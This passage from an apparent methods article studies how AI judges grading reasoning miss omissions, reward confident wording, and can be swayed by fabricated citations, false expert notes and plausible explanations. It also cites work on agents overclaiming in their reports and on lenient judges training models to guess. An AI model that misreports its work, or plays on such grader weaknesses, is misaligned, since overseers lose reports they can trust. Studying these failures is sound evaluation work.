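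The rule missing from the example solution was in the puzzle, so a competent reader could have filled it in. The solution might therefore count as complete under the definition used in the invented test. Wu and colleagues also show the opposite error, in which a judge rejected a valid step because it combined several inferences. These are single cases, so they can't show how often either error occurs.

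Naik and colleagues give a clearer example from olympiad mathematics. A proof omitted part of a case analysis, and GPT-OSS-120B invented the central missing argument and accepted the proof. When Naik and colleagues instead asked the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial, it identified the incomplete analysis, so it evidently had the knowledge to see the gap. They report that this behaviour was common in all the models they examined, but they don't give a rate.

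Filling gaps from general knowledge can't explain all the results on clinical notes. A judge that knows a lot of medicine still doesn't know that a particular patient is allergic to an antibiotic. It could read about the allergy in the transcript and not notice that the note omits it, but Fox and colleagues' experiments don't test for this.

The remaining possibility is that judges detect the gaps but apply a more lenient standard than the labellers. This can't explain the results on deleted lines or on words with double letters, where an entry is either missing or present. It also doesn't fit the clinical notes well. When Fox and colleagues told the yes/no judge to check for completeness as well as support, it rejected 40% of notes with omissions, up from 10%, but it also rejected 32% of correct notes, up from 9%. If the judge had already been detecting the omissions and accepting them,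 the new instruction should have affected mainly the notes that had them.

In proofs, a difference in standards is more plausible, because even experts disagree about which steps a proof may leave out. The strict judges in complex analysis seem to be an example. But unclear instructions are probably not the whole problem. Gonzalez and colleagues tried a stricter rubric that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them, and the judges' average scores fell by only a few hundredths.

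A tester can get some idea of which explanation applies by reading the judge's reasons for accepting incomplete responses, which it did 70 times in the invented test. For example, if the judge writes that the proof omitting remainder 2 covers every case, it probably didn't notice the gap. If it writes that n + 1 is a multiple of 3 when the remainder is 2, it has supplied the missing case. If it writes that the proof omits an easy case but is otherwise fine, it is using a more lenient standard. These reasons are only a guide, because a model's explanation doesn't always reflect what produced its verdict.

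### Stronger models and human reviewers

More reasoning helps, at least with some prompts. When Fox and colleagues let one of their judges reason at length and raised its limit to 12,000 tokens, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. With their specialised omission prompt, it hardly improved, from 0.64 to 0.65. Detection of added facts also improved with reasoning, so the difference between the two kinds of error didn't shrink, although this comparison used only 20 pairs with added or altered facts. Discrimination remained at about chance when the omitted information was fully restated elsewhere in the note.

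The choice of model matters too. When Fox and colleagues ran two of their designs on a Gemini model, the better design had a paired discrimination of 0.96 on added or altered facts and 0.68 on omissions. Across runs on single notes, it rejected only about 20% of those with an omission and at most 3.6% of the correct ones. No GPT-based judge with the same prompts separated the two groups as clearly. Part of the Gemini model's advantage may come from reasoning, which the team couldn't switch off.

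Reasoning made a much larger difference when the task had a clear rule. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to write out every word on a list that satisfied a mechanical rule, and its F1 rose from 0.67 to 0.98 when it could reason first, presumably because it could then check the words one at a time. This suggests that models can avoid omissions when they know exactly what to look for, although the test involved writing answer keys, and reviewing them may be different. In AbsenceBench, reasoning improved scores by only about 8% and used some 8,000 extra tokens per document. The models it tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date.

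The best evidence that strong judges can detect gaps comes from Naik and colleagues' April 2026 study of olympiad proofs. Averaged over three datasets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On IMO-GradingBench, GPT-5.2 accepted 5% of the flawed proofs. Roughly a third of the flawed proofs were "almost correct", so even if all the ones it accepted were of this kind, it accepted at most about 15% of the almost correct proofs. Some of these must have contained gaps. But GPT-5.2 also rejected some correct proofs, so it may have rejected some of the almost correct ones for reasons other than a gap.

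It isn't clear why GPT-5.2 Pro, a version of the same model, accepted 38% of the flawed proofs in Gonzalez and colleagues' study. University mathematics may be harder to check than olympiad problems, and Naik and colleagues set a stricter pass mark. The scoring format is probably not the reason, because Gonzalez and colleagues found the same leniency with a plain pass/fail prompt. A tester can't assume that a judge that catches gaps in one subject will catch them in another.

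People may not share the judges' particular difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. Working without the source document, the physicians caught omissions and factual errors at about the same low rate, between a quarter and a third of each. This suggests that reviewers don't inevitably find omissions harder to catch. In other studies that Fox and colleagues collected, people caught up to 92% of errors, depending on the task and on whether they had the source.

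This also affects the labels in a test set. An expert who reads a response without a list of what it should contain may miss the same gap as the judge and label the response correct. The judge's mistake then counts as a correct acceptance, and its specificity on incomplete responses looks higher than it is.

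## Testing whether a judge rewards unwarranted confidence

The judge in the invented test accepts 92 of 100 correct responses and 45 of 100 overconfident ones, for a J of 0.47. These two rates don't show why it rejects the other 55 overconfident responses. It may notice that their conclusions are firmer than their support, or it may react to confident wording or weak evidence alone. Only a judge that reacts to the mismatch between confidence and evidence can detect overconfidence in general.

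### Four versions of each response

To separate these explanations, the tester writes four versions of each response. Two have strong support and two have weak support, and each pair has one firm and one hedged conclusion. Here are the right verdicts for a question about a blood pressure drug:

| | Firm: "the drug lowers blood pressure" | Hedged: "the drug may lower blood pressure" |
|---|---|---|
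| Strong support: several large trials agree | Accept | Accept |
| Weak support: one small trial | Reject | Accept |

The hedged claim with strong support is too cautious, but it passes because it is not overconfident. The hedged claim with weak support passes only if the question allows an uncertain answer. If the question requires a proof, a hedged partial argument is still incomplete, so the design works better for questions about evidence.

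The firm and hedged versions should differ only in certainty. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) takes a similar approach, randomly assigning hedged, neutral or confident wording to explanations with and without errors and checking that the edits don't change things like length. Even harmless-looking words can change a claim. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model asked to pad 46 sentences with filler added phrases such as "as is well known". For about two thirds of the sentences, at least two of the three annotators thought the padding had changed how much the sentence claimed. Automatically filtering out such phrases reduced the share to 11%.

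### Working through the acceptance rates

Suppose the invented judge sees 100 responses of each kind. The two firm versions have the acceptance rates from the main test, and the two hedged ones are new:

| | Firm | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 92% | 70% |
| Weak support | 45% | 30% |

The effect of tone is the average gain from firm wording, and the effect of support is the average gain from strong evidence:

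$$\text{tone} = \frac{(92-70)+(45-30)}{2} = 18.5 \qquad \text{support} = \frac{(92-45)+(70-30)}{2} = 43.5$$

The interaction is how much more support matters when the wording is firm:

$$\text{interaction} = (92-45)-(70-30) = 7$$

All three are in percentage points. They are easier to interpret next to some idealised judges:

| Judge reacts to | Strong, firm | Strong, hedged | Weak, firm | Weak, hedged | Tone | Support | Interaction |
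|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 95 | 95 | 5 | 95 | −45 | 45 | 90 |
| Tone | 90 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Support | 90 | 90 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Invented judge | 92 | 70 | 45 | 30 | 18.5 | 43.5 | 7 |

The invented judge responds mostly to support and has a weaker preference for firm wording. Its J of 0.47 is therefore weak evidence of whether it can detect overconfidence. This is clearest in the weak-support row, where acceptance falls from 45% to 30% when a response softens its claim to what one small trial can justify, although it should rise to nearly 100%.

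A judge that checks whether an answer's confidence fits its evidence has a large negative tone effect, because it rejects firm wording when the evidence is weak. A tone effect of zero is therefore the wrong target, since a judge unaffected by tone would ignore overconfidence.

The interaction also needs more data than the other two effects. With 100 responses in each cell, the 95% interval is roughly 10 to 27 points for tone but −10 to 24 for the interaction. (This treats the cells as independent. Since all four versions answer the same question, resampling whole questions is better.)

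### How judges react to hedging

Early evidence that judges penalise hedging comes from EMBER, a benchmark in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). It contains 2,000 model answers to factual questions, each with a human verdict. GPT-4o rewrote every answer in a strengthened version (for example, "I am confident that...") and a hedged one, and people corrected the rewrites. Five judges then compared each version with a reference answer. These are the results of three of them on answers by GPT-4:

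| Judge | Wording | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Plain | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| | Strengthened | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| | Hedged | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| | Strengthened | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| | Hedged | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Plain | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| | Strengthened | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| | Hedged | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

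Most judges preferred plain wording to strengthened wording, and strengthened wording to hedged wording. Hedging made Llama-3-8B reject about half of the correct answers. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted hedged answers slightly more often. So these judges didn't reward emphatic language, but the plain wording they preferred is already a firm claim.

The penalty for hedging could reverse a ranking. In direct comparisons judged by Llama-3-70B, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo 58.6% of the time. With hedges added to its answers, GPT-4o won only 22.8% of the time.

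Human graders in the same study were about 87% accurate with all three kinds of wording, though each group graded only 100 answers. People may be less even-handed when choosing which response they prefer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the human choices developers use for training are biased against hedges. A reward model, which scores responses during training, gave plain statements an average of 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), reward models favoured whichever copy of a response had the higher confidence score attached, whether the response was good or bad.

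EMBER can't show whether a judge reacts to how well an answer's confidence matches its support. The judges had to decide whether an answer was correct, so ideally their verdicts would stay the same however confident the wording was. A judge could achieve that and still accept every unsupported claim that happened to be true.

### Assertive wording and false authority in newer judges

Some 2026 judges resist assertive wording fairly well. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three judges 500 pairs of answers, each with an assertive wrong answer and a hesitant right one. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, and the other two did so about 92–93% of the time. Fabricated citations misled the judges much more often. When the wrong answer included them, the three judges chose the right answer 78.8%, 71.2% and 51.0% of the time, the last about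 chance. Warning the judges about this bias in the prompt raised those rates to 90.6%, 82.8% and 74.8%.

The result for assertive wording is weaker than it looks because every wrong answer was assertive and every right one was hedged. A judge that always chose the hedged answer would have scored 100%. The test also had no neutrally worded version, so it can't show how many of the errors came from tone.

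*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) avoided the first problem for several cues, including citations and emotional tone, by testing each cue on the better answer as well as on the worse one. The study covered eight typed decision models, which output a probability for each option instead of text, and seven ordinary judges. An invented citation raised the median decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81% when it was on the worse answer, and lowered it to 41% when it was on the better answer. The decision models tended to choose the answer without the citation, so a test with citations only on worse answers would have made this bias look like an improvement. Citations on the better answer also changed the verdicts of the 2026 language-model judges.

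These results seem to conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, whose judges were misled by false citations. The judges and tasks differed, and some of the citations in the later study were implausible, so avoiding them may have been reasonable. A tester can't assume that a cue will bias a new judge in the same direction as earlier ones. Matching a judge's probabilities to frequencies doesn't solve this, since Lukassen and colleagues found that the better-calibrated decision models were no less biased.

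How a judge reaches its verdict can also affect how much it favours an assertive tone. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) rewrote one of two equivalent summaries in a more assertive tone and showed both to five small open models. Verdicts moved towards the assertive summary by 4–11 percentage points when the judge answered directly, and by 8–14 when it first assessed accuracy, completeness and other criteria. When the judge had to quote its evidence before scoring, the shift was at most 2 points. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise.

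Confident language elsewhere in the judge's prompt can also mislead the judge. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that were agents able to run code and inspect files. A false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In a related test with one judge, the effect grew steadily as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". These results are a good reason to keep earlier reviewers' opinions out of the judge's prompt, though they don't test the effect of the response's own tone.

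### Plausible explanations

A response doesn't need to sound bold to win acceptance. In an October 2026 study, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 judges 180 questions about images, each with a proposed answer. They kept the answer fixed and changed only the explanation. The average rates were:

| Explanation | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
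|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Plain justification | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Deliberately persuasive | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

Explanations made the judges accept more correct answers and more wrong ones. Cai and colleagues separated the judges' willingness to accept an answer (the criterion) from their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination). The criterion shifted clearly towards acceptance, while discrimination did not clearly change on average. Adjusting the acceptance threshold can correct only the criterion. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so a tester looking only at accuracy would have missed a 12–14 point drop in specificity, the share of wrong answers the judges rejected.

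Persuasive language itself made little difference. Across 41 persuasion techniques, how rhetorical the explanations were did not correlate with how much they reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Empty explanations made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from another question made them much stricter. The judges seem to have been swayed by specific support for the answer, even when the image contradicted it.

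The effect varied between judges, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected slightly more wrong answers when they came with explanations. But persuasive explanations could mislead judges even when they could usually answer the question themselves. On a separate set of easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time, these explanations lowered the average rejection rate for wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

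The weak arguments in the four-cell test should therefore be plausible and specific. If they are obviously weak, the judge may reject them but still accept the more convincing ones that real models write.

### Direct evidence on fit

Most of these studies change the tone or presentation of answers that are either right or wrong, or better or worse. Few label whether a claim's confidence fits its evidence. The most direct test is Chen and colleagues' study of padding and other edits. Annotators compared an original sentence with an edited one, without knowing which was which, and decided whether the edit made it claim more than the evidence allowed. Seven AI judges then graded the sentences. The team set each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its verdicts stayed the same after harmless edits, such as reformatting.

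| Edit | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Harmless edits | 5.5% |
| Removing a hedge | 21.0% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing the conditions of the finding | 37.9% |
| Widening the claim to more cases (average of four kinds) | 38.3% |

The first row is a baseline for the others, because a judge that changed its verdict at random would also react to many overclaims. With that baseline subtracted, removing a hedge changed only about 15% of verdicts. The judges were better at noticing when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim more certain. The difference was 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19) and was in the same direction for all seven judges.

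These were mostly small or inexpensive models, and their results varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56% of the overclaims and Llama 4 Scout on 9%. Stronger current judges may do better, but none of the studies above tests them on all four cells with human labels for fit.

Some existing materials could help fill this gap. *RIGOURATE* (2026) scores how far claims in scientific papers exceed the papers' own evidence. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, has a judge rate the evidence for a claim and, separately, whether the claim's strength is accurate, overstated or understated. Labelling is easier when the evidence is a simple record. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), the judge receives an agent's report and a record of which files the agent opened. If the agent claims to have read every file in full but left at least one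 unopened, and no caveat in the report excuses this, the judge labels the report an overclaim.

### Two opposite errors and what they teach

A judge's false acceptance rate rises when it accepts an overconfident claim, and its sensitivity falls when it rejects a properly cautious one. The second error won't show up if every correct response in the test set is firm. Suppose half of the correct responses in real use are firm claims with strong support and half are hedged claims with weak support. The invented judge's sensitivity would then be (0.92 + 0.30)/2 = 0.61 instead of 0.92, and its J for overconfidence would fall from 0.47 to 0.16.

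If the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, the two errors reinforce each other. A model with weak evidence receives an average reward of 0.45 for a firm claim and 0.30 for a hedged one, so training favours the firm claim.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) studies what models learn from a judge's mistakes. When a judge rewarded an individual wrong answer, the model mostly learned it for that question alone. Preferences about an answer's form carried over to other questions much more. Models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A preference for confident wording would probably carry over too, since it also concerns form, but the paper didn't test this.

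The researchers tested whether models learn to say "I don't know". With a lenient judge, Llama-3.1-8B never learned to say it and gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when an answer key supplied the rewards. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then refused to name 98% of the capitals of this kind that it had previously known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", the model correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

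Telling models the penalty for errors may not be enough to make them abstain. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 frontier models of the time almost never abstained, even when they were told in the prompt that the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one.

Penalties during training can work if they are large enough. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs λ. A model that is right with probability *p* gains from answering as long as

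$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a small model that was right 70% of the time, the penalty threshold was about 2.3. When the penalty was below the threshold, the trained model abstained on only 1–3% of problems. When the penalty was four times the threshold, the model abstained even on problems it had always solved before.

A lenient judge raises this threshold. Suppose the judge accepts 92% of right answers and 45% of confident wrong ones. If a model is right 70% of the time, the judge accepts its answers with probability 0.92 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.78, and the threshold rises to about 3.5. With a penalty of 3, the model would still score better on average by guessing under this judge, although admitting doubt would score better under perfect grading.

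## Telling a misplaced threshold from a judge that cannot separate

The judge in the invented test accepts 70 of 100 incomplete responses. If it scores incomplete responses well below correct ones, its threshold is too low, and raising the threshold fixes the problem. If the two groups' scores largely overlap, a higher threshold rejects correct responses along with incomplete ones.

You can't tell from J alone whether a judge has a misplaced threshold or can't separate correct responses from flawed ones. On overconfident responses, the invented judge has a J of 0.47, because it accepts 92% of correct responses and 45% of overconfident ones. Suppose another judge accepts 99% and 50%, for a J of 0.49. A stricter threshold could raise the second judge's J to about 0.76, but the first judge's to only about 0.56.

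### Separation and criterion

These estimates come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make yes/no decisions from uncertain evidence. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) applies it to airport security officers. An officer flags a bag if the evidence for a prohibited item in its X-ray image exceeds a cut-off called the criterion. An officer who lowers the criterion catches more prohibited items but also flags more harmless bags, and is no better at telling the two kinds of bag apart.

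For a judge, the evidence is the score and the criterion is the threshold. The simplest version of the theory assumes that the scores of correct and flawed responses follow normal distributions with the same spread. Separation, written d′ ("d-prime"), is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. With sensitivity $S$ and false acceptance rate $F$,

$$d' = z(S) - z(F) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(S) + z(F)\right]$$

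Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.92)$ is about 1.41. The criterion $c$ is the threshold's signed distance from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative $c$ means the judge leans towards acceptance.

For incomplete responses, d′ is 1.405 − 0.524 = 0.88. The same calculation for each kind of flaw gives:

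| Flaw | d′ | c | AUC | J now | Highest J at any threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong step | 2.81 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Overconfident | 1.53 | −0.64 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Incomplete | 0.88 | −0.96 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

The judge has one threshold, but $c$ differs between rows because each flaw has a different average score and so a different midpoint. The threshold is already optimal for wrong steps. It is too lenient for the other two flaws, but moving it would raise J for incomplete responses only to 0.34.

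Moving the threshold also affects everything else the judge grades:

| Threshold set to | Correct accepted | Wrong step accepted | Overconfident accepted | Incomplete accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | 92% | 8% | 45% | 70% |
| Accept 80% of correct responses | 80% | 2% | 25% | 48% |
| Maximise J for incomplete responses | 67% | 1% | 14% | 33% |
| Accept only 10% of incomplete responses | 34% | under 1% | 3% | 10% |

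To cut the false acceptance rate for incomplete responses to 10%, the tester would have to reject about two thirds of the correct ones, which is too many for all but a few uses.

When a judge accepts all or none of the responses in a group, its acceptance rate needs a small correction before it can be used to calculate d′, because $z(1)$ and $z(0)$ are infinite. The usual correction, which *Search efforts and face recognition* applies to human observers, adds 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total. A judge that accepts 100 of 100 correct responses then has a sensitivity of 100.5/101, or 0.995. When sensitivity is this close to 1, a few responses can change d′ substantially. If the second judge in the opening comparison had accepted 97 correct responses instead of 99, its d′ would have been 1.88 instead of 2.33.

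### Why real scores are better than the formula

The assumption of equal spread may be wrong. Sterchi and colleagues had 31 professional screeners examine bags under normal instructions and when told to flag bags more readily. The second instruction should have changed only the criterion, but d′ fell as well. Another measure, which allowed the evidence to vary more for bags with prohibited items than for harmless ones, stayed constant. The evidence may vary more for bags with prohibited items because some of those items are much easier to spot than others.

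Incomplete responses probably vary in the same way, since some gaps are obvious and others subtle. A more general formula for the AUC, given in *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, allows for this:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of $z$. In a test of a judge, $\mu$ is the distance between the two average scores and $\sigma$ is the spread of the incomplete responses' scores, both in units of the correct responses' spread. When the spreads are equal, the formula reduces to $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, which gave the 0.73 in the table.

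If the scores of incomplete responses vary 1.67 times as much as those of correct ones, the ratio Sterchi and colleagues used, the same acceptance rates of 92% and 70% imply an AUC of only 0.61. Cutting the false acceptance rate to 10% would then leave 5% of correct responses accepted instead of 34%. The tester can't tell from a single pair of rates which assumption about the spread of scores is right. The d′ calculation is only a first estimate, and the tester should measure the whole ROC curve whenever the judge can produce scores.

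### Getting a score from a yes/no judge

A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. If the provider exposes these probabilities, the tester can use them to get a continuous score from a yes/no judge without changing its prompt. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) add up the probabilities of the variants of each word, then divide the total for "yes" by the combined total for "yes" and "no".

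These probabilities often cluster near 0 or 1. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) recommends using the log-odds, $\ln(P_{\text{yes}}/P_{\text{no}})$, which keep the responses in the same order but spread out nearly equal values. Probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99999 look identical after rounding, while their log-odds are 9.2 and 11.5. This doesn't always help, since some of the models in that study produced scores so close to all-or-nothing that there was no useful threshold to tune.

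Reading a judge's verdict probabilities at the wrong point in its answer gives a misleading score. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, examined judges that choose the better of two responses. Three small Qwen3 judges did not begin their answer with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. For those pairs, the verdict probabilities at the first position mostly favoured whichever response was shown first. Probabilities can also be read too late. According to *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), when a judge writes out its reasoning before the verdict, the verdict only repeats a decision already made in the reasoning, so its probability is a poor measure of how close the decision was.

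Many of the strongest judges don't expose probabilities. The tester can instead run the judge 10 or 20 times and use the share of acceptances as the score, or ask for a rating from 0 to 10. Both scores are coarse. In Fox and colleagues' study of clinical notes, a judge that rated each note once gave both versions the same rating in 63% of the pairs with an omission. Averaging eight ratings reduced the ties to 41%, but paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634, so reducing the ties revealed little additional separation.

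*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) reports that temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, changed both separation and the threshold. Raising the temperature is therefore not a substitute for moving the threshold alone.

If a judge gives only a single verdict per response, software may still print an "AUC", but that figure is balanced accuracy. For the invented judge on incomplete responses, it would be (0.92 + 0.30)/2 = 0.61, which is not comparable with an AUC of 0.73 from continuous scores.

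### What a new prompt usually changes

Most developers rewrite the prompt instead of moving a numerical threshold, and this does change how strict the judge is. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that relaxing the grading rules for four safety judges changed between 32% and 70% of their verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes were towards leniency.

The effect on separation is usually smaller. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent reasoning models compare 600 answers with a reference answer. False acceptances made up 81.3% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, but overall accuracy hardly changed. It averaged 96.5%, which is inflated because most of the labels came from near-unanimous votes among the judges.

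In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured d′ and the criterion directly, but for decisions about refusing requests rather than judging reasoning. They tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on safe and unsafe requests. After they accounted for differences between models, the type of system prompt explained about 29% of the remaining variation in the criterion and 8% in d′. Every model refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. The models differed greatly in d′, so a tester who needs better separation may gain more from switching models than from rewording the system prompt.

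### Three rubrics for incomplete medical answers

The clearest example involving incomplete responses comes from *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, April 2026), which tested whether judges could recognise medical answers that omit something a patient needs to know. The judges were Llama 3.3-70B, OpenBioLLM-70B (a version of Llama with extra biomedical training) and GPT-5 Mini. They applied three rubrics: a three-point scale for missing content, a five-point scale based on potential harm, and a checklist written for each question.

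The answers came from two datasets, MedExpert and HealthBench. In MedExpert, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers and rated their severity. DeLucia and colleagues counted an answer as incomplete if it had an omission worse than mild, which made 34% incomplete. From HealthBench, they took 1,281 conversations in which physicians had listed what a good answer should contain. They counted an answer as complete if it met at least 75% of those criteria, which made 77% incomplete.

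The AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56 on MedExpert and between 0.50 and 0.66 on HealthBench. GPT-5 Mini with the five-point scale did best, and the biomedical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, a hospital using one of these judges would have had to send 90–92% of all answers to clinicians, so the judge would have saved them almost no work.

DeLucia and colleagues then added graded examples to the prompts for the two scales, along with instructions to search for missing information and reason in four steps. These are some of the results on HealthBench. The sensitivities follow from the published precision and recall, and F1 counts rejection as the positive verdict:

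| Judge | Examples added | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, three-point scale | No | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| | Yes | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama, five-point scale | No | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| | Yes | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 Mini, three-point scale | No | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| | Yes | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

F1 rose every time. For Llama with the five-point scale, the rise came almost entirely from a change of threshold, since the judge rejected many more answers of both kinds and its AUC stayed the same. GPT-5 Mini got worse at separating the two groups even as its F1 improved. F1 is a poor guide here because most of the answers are incomplete. A judge that rejected every answer would have an F1 of 0.87, higher than any judge in the study outside the circular condition described below.

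The largest jump, from 0.07 to 0.61, is harder to interpret. DeLucia and colleagues attribute it to a threshold shift, but the AUC also rose by 0.10. The examples may have helped the judge recognise omissions. Alternatively, Llama may have been giving nearly every answer the same rating on the three-point scale, which pulls the AUC towards 0.5, and the examples may only have made it use more of the scale.

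DeLucia and colleagues rightly excluded the checklist condition, which produced an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on HealthBench. The labels there came from GPT-4.1, which had checked each answer against the physicians' criteria. The judges in this condition checked the same answers against the same criteria, so they were largely repeating the procedure that had produced the labels. The other HealthBench results also depend on GPT-4.1's grading, so the MedExpert figures are the better test of agreement with clinicians.

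The judge often reached the same verdict as the clinician for different reasons. In the 8,725 cases where both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6%, partly in 45.2%, and not at all in 30.2%. For one answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician objected that it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge objected that it didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as preeclampsia. If a developer had revised the answer using only the judge's objections, it would still have lacked the warning about falling weights.

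GPT-5 Mini did this matching, and it was also one of the judges, so the percentages are approximate. It also classified the reasons for wrong acceptances. In 49–77% of these cases, depending on the rubric, the judge showed no awareness of the omission the clinician had identified. Adding examples to the three-point scale reduced this share from 77% to 50%, but the share in which the judge noticed the omission and dismissed it as unimportant rose by 27 points. Part of the remaining problem was therefore a disagreement about severity.

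None of the three models was among the strongest available in April 2026, and GPT-5 Mini is a smaller model in its family. The study is good evidence that a prompt can greatly improve F1 without improving separation, but a current frontier model may have a higher AUC than these three did.

### Five remedies for missed omissions

Fox and colleagues found the same pattern with stricter controls. Their judges were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered facts, so the team tried five ways to fix this. Each row shows one representative comparison:

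| Change to the judge | Notes with an omission rejected | Correct notes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Check completeness as well as support | 9.6% → 40.3% | 8.9% → 31.8% |
| Give a score instead of yes/no | 40.3% → 4.7% | 31.8% → 5.7% |
| Run eight times instead of once | 4.7% → 8.3% | 5.7% → 6.5% |
| Add an instruction to report omissions | 13.1% → 25.6% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| Let software optimise the prompt | 13.0% → 8.4% | 6.4% → 6.4% |

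The first change moved $c$ from −1.33 to −0.36 but raised d′ only from 0.04 to 0.23. The switch to a score then reversed most of the increase in strictness. On average, each of the first three changes improved paired discrimination by only 0.04 to 0.05.

The fourth row is the exception. Composo's production judge had a line in its prompt stating that omissions are not errors. Deleting the line didn't help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions nearly doubled the share the judge caught, with no increase in wrongly rejected notes. J was still only about 0.14.

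The last remedy the team tried was GEPA, a program that rewrites the prompt based on the judge's mistakes and keeps versions that score better. One winning prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original prompt on 47 new ones. Another wrongly rejected 9.1% of correct notes during development and 21.9% on new data. The search ran every candidate prompt without room to reason, so a search that allowed more reasoning might have found a better prompt.

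The team also checked whether it had set the thresholds badly. For the four designs that gave scores, the threshold with the highest J was between 8.2 and 8.5 out of 10, not far from the 7 and 8 already in use.

A stricter prompt can seem to improve a judge when it only shifts the threshold, even if the judge already has useful separation. In a test on MEDEC, the set of medical texts with wrong statements, asking the judge to check completeness as well raised the share of flawed texts it caught from 87.8% to 96.8%. Testing only flawed texts would have missed that the share of correct texts it rejected also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%, so J fell from 0.35 to 0.24. The AUC was about 0.80 for both prompts, and at thresholds that wrongly rejected 10% of correct texts, both caught the same share of errors.

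### Costs and the choice of threshold

No single error rate is acceptable everywhere. A developer choosing practice problems may tolerate incomplete solutions that a hospital could not. Suppose a share $\pi$ of responses is correct, accepting a flawed response costs $C_A$, and rejecting a correct one costs $C_R$. The average cost per response is

$$\pi(1-S)\,C_R + (1-\pi)F\,C_A$$

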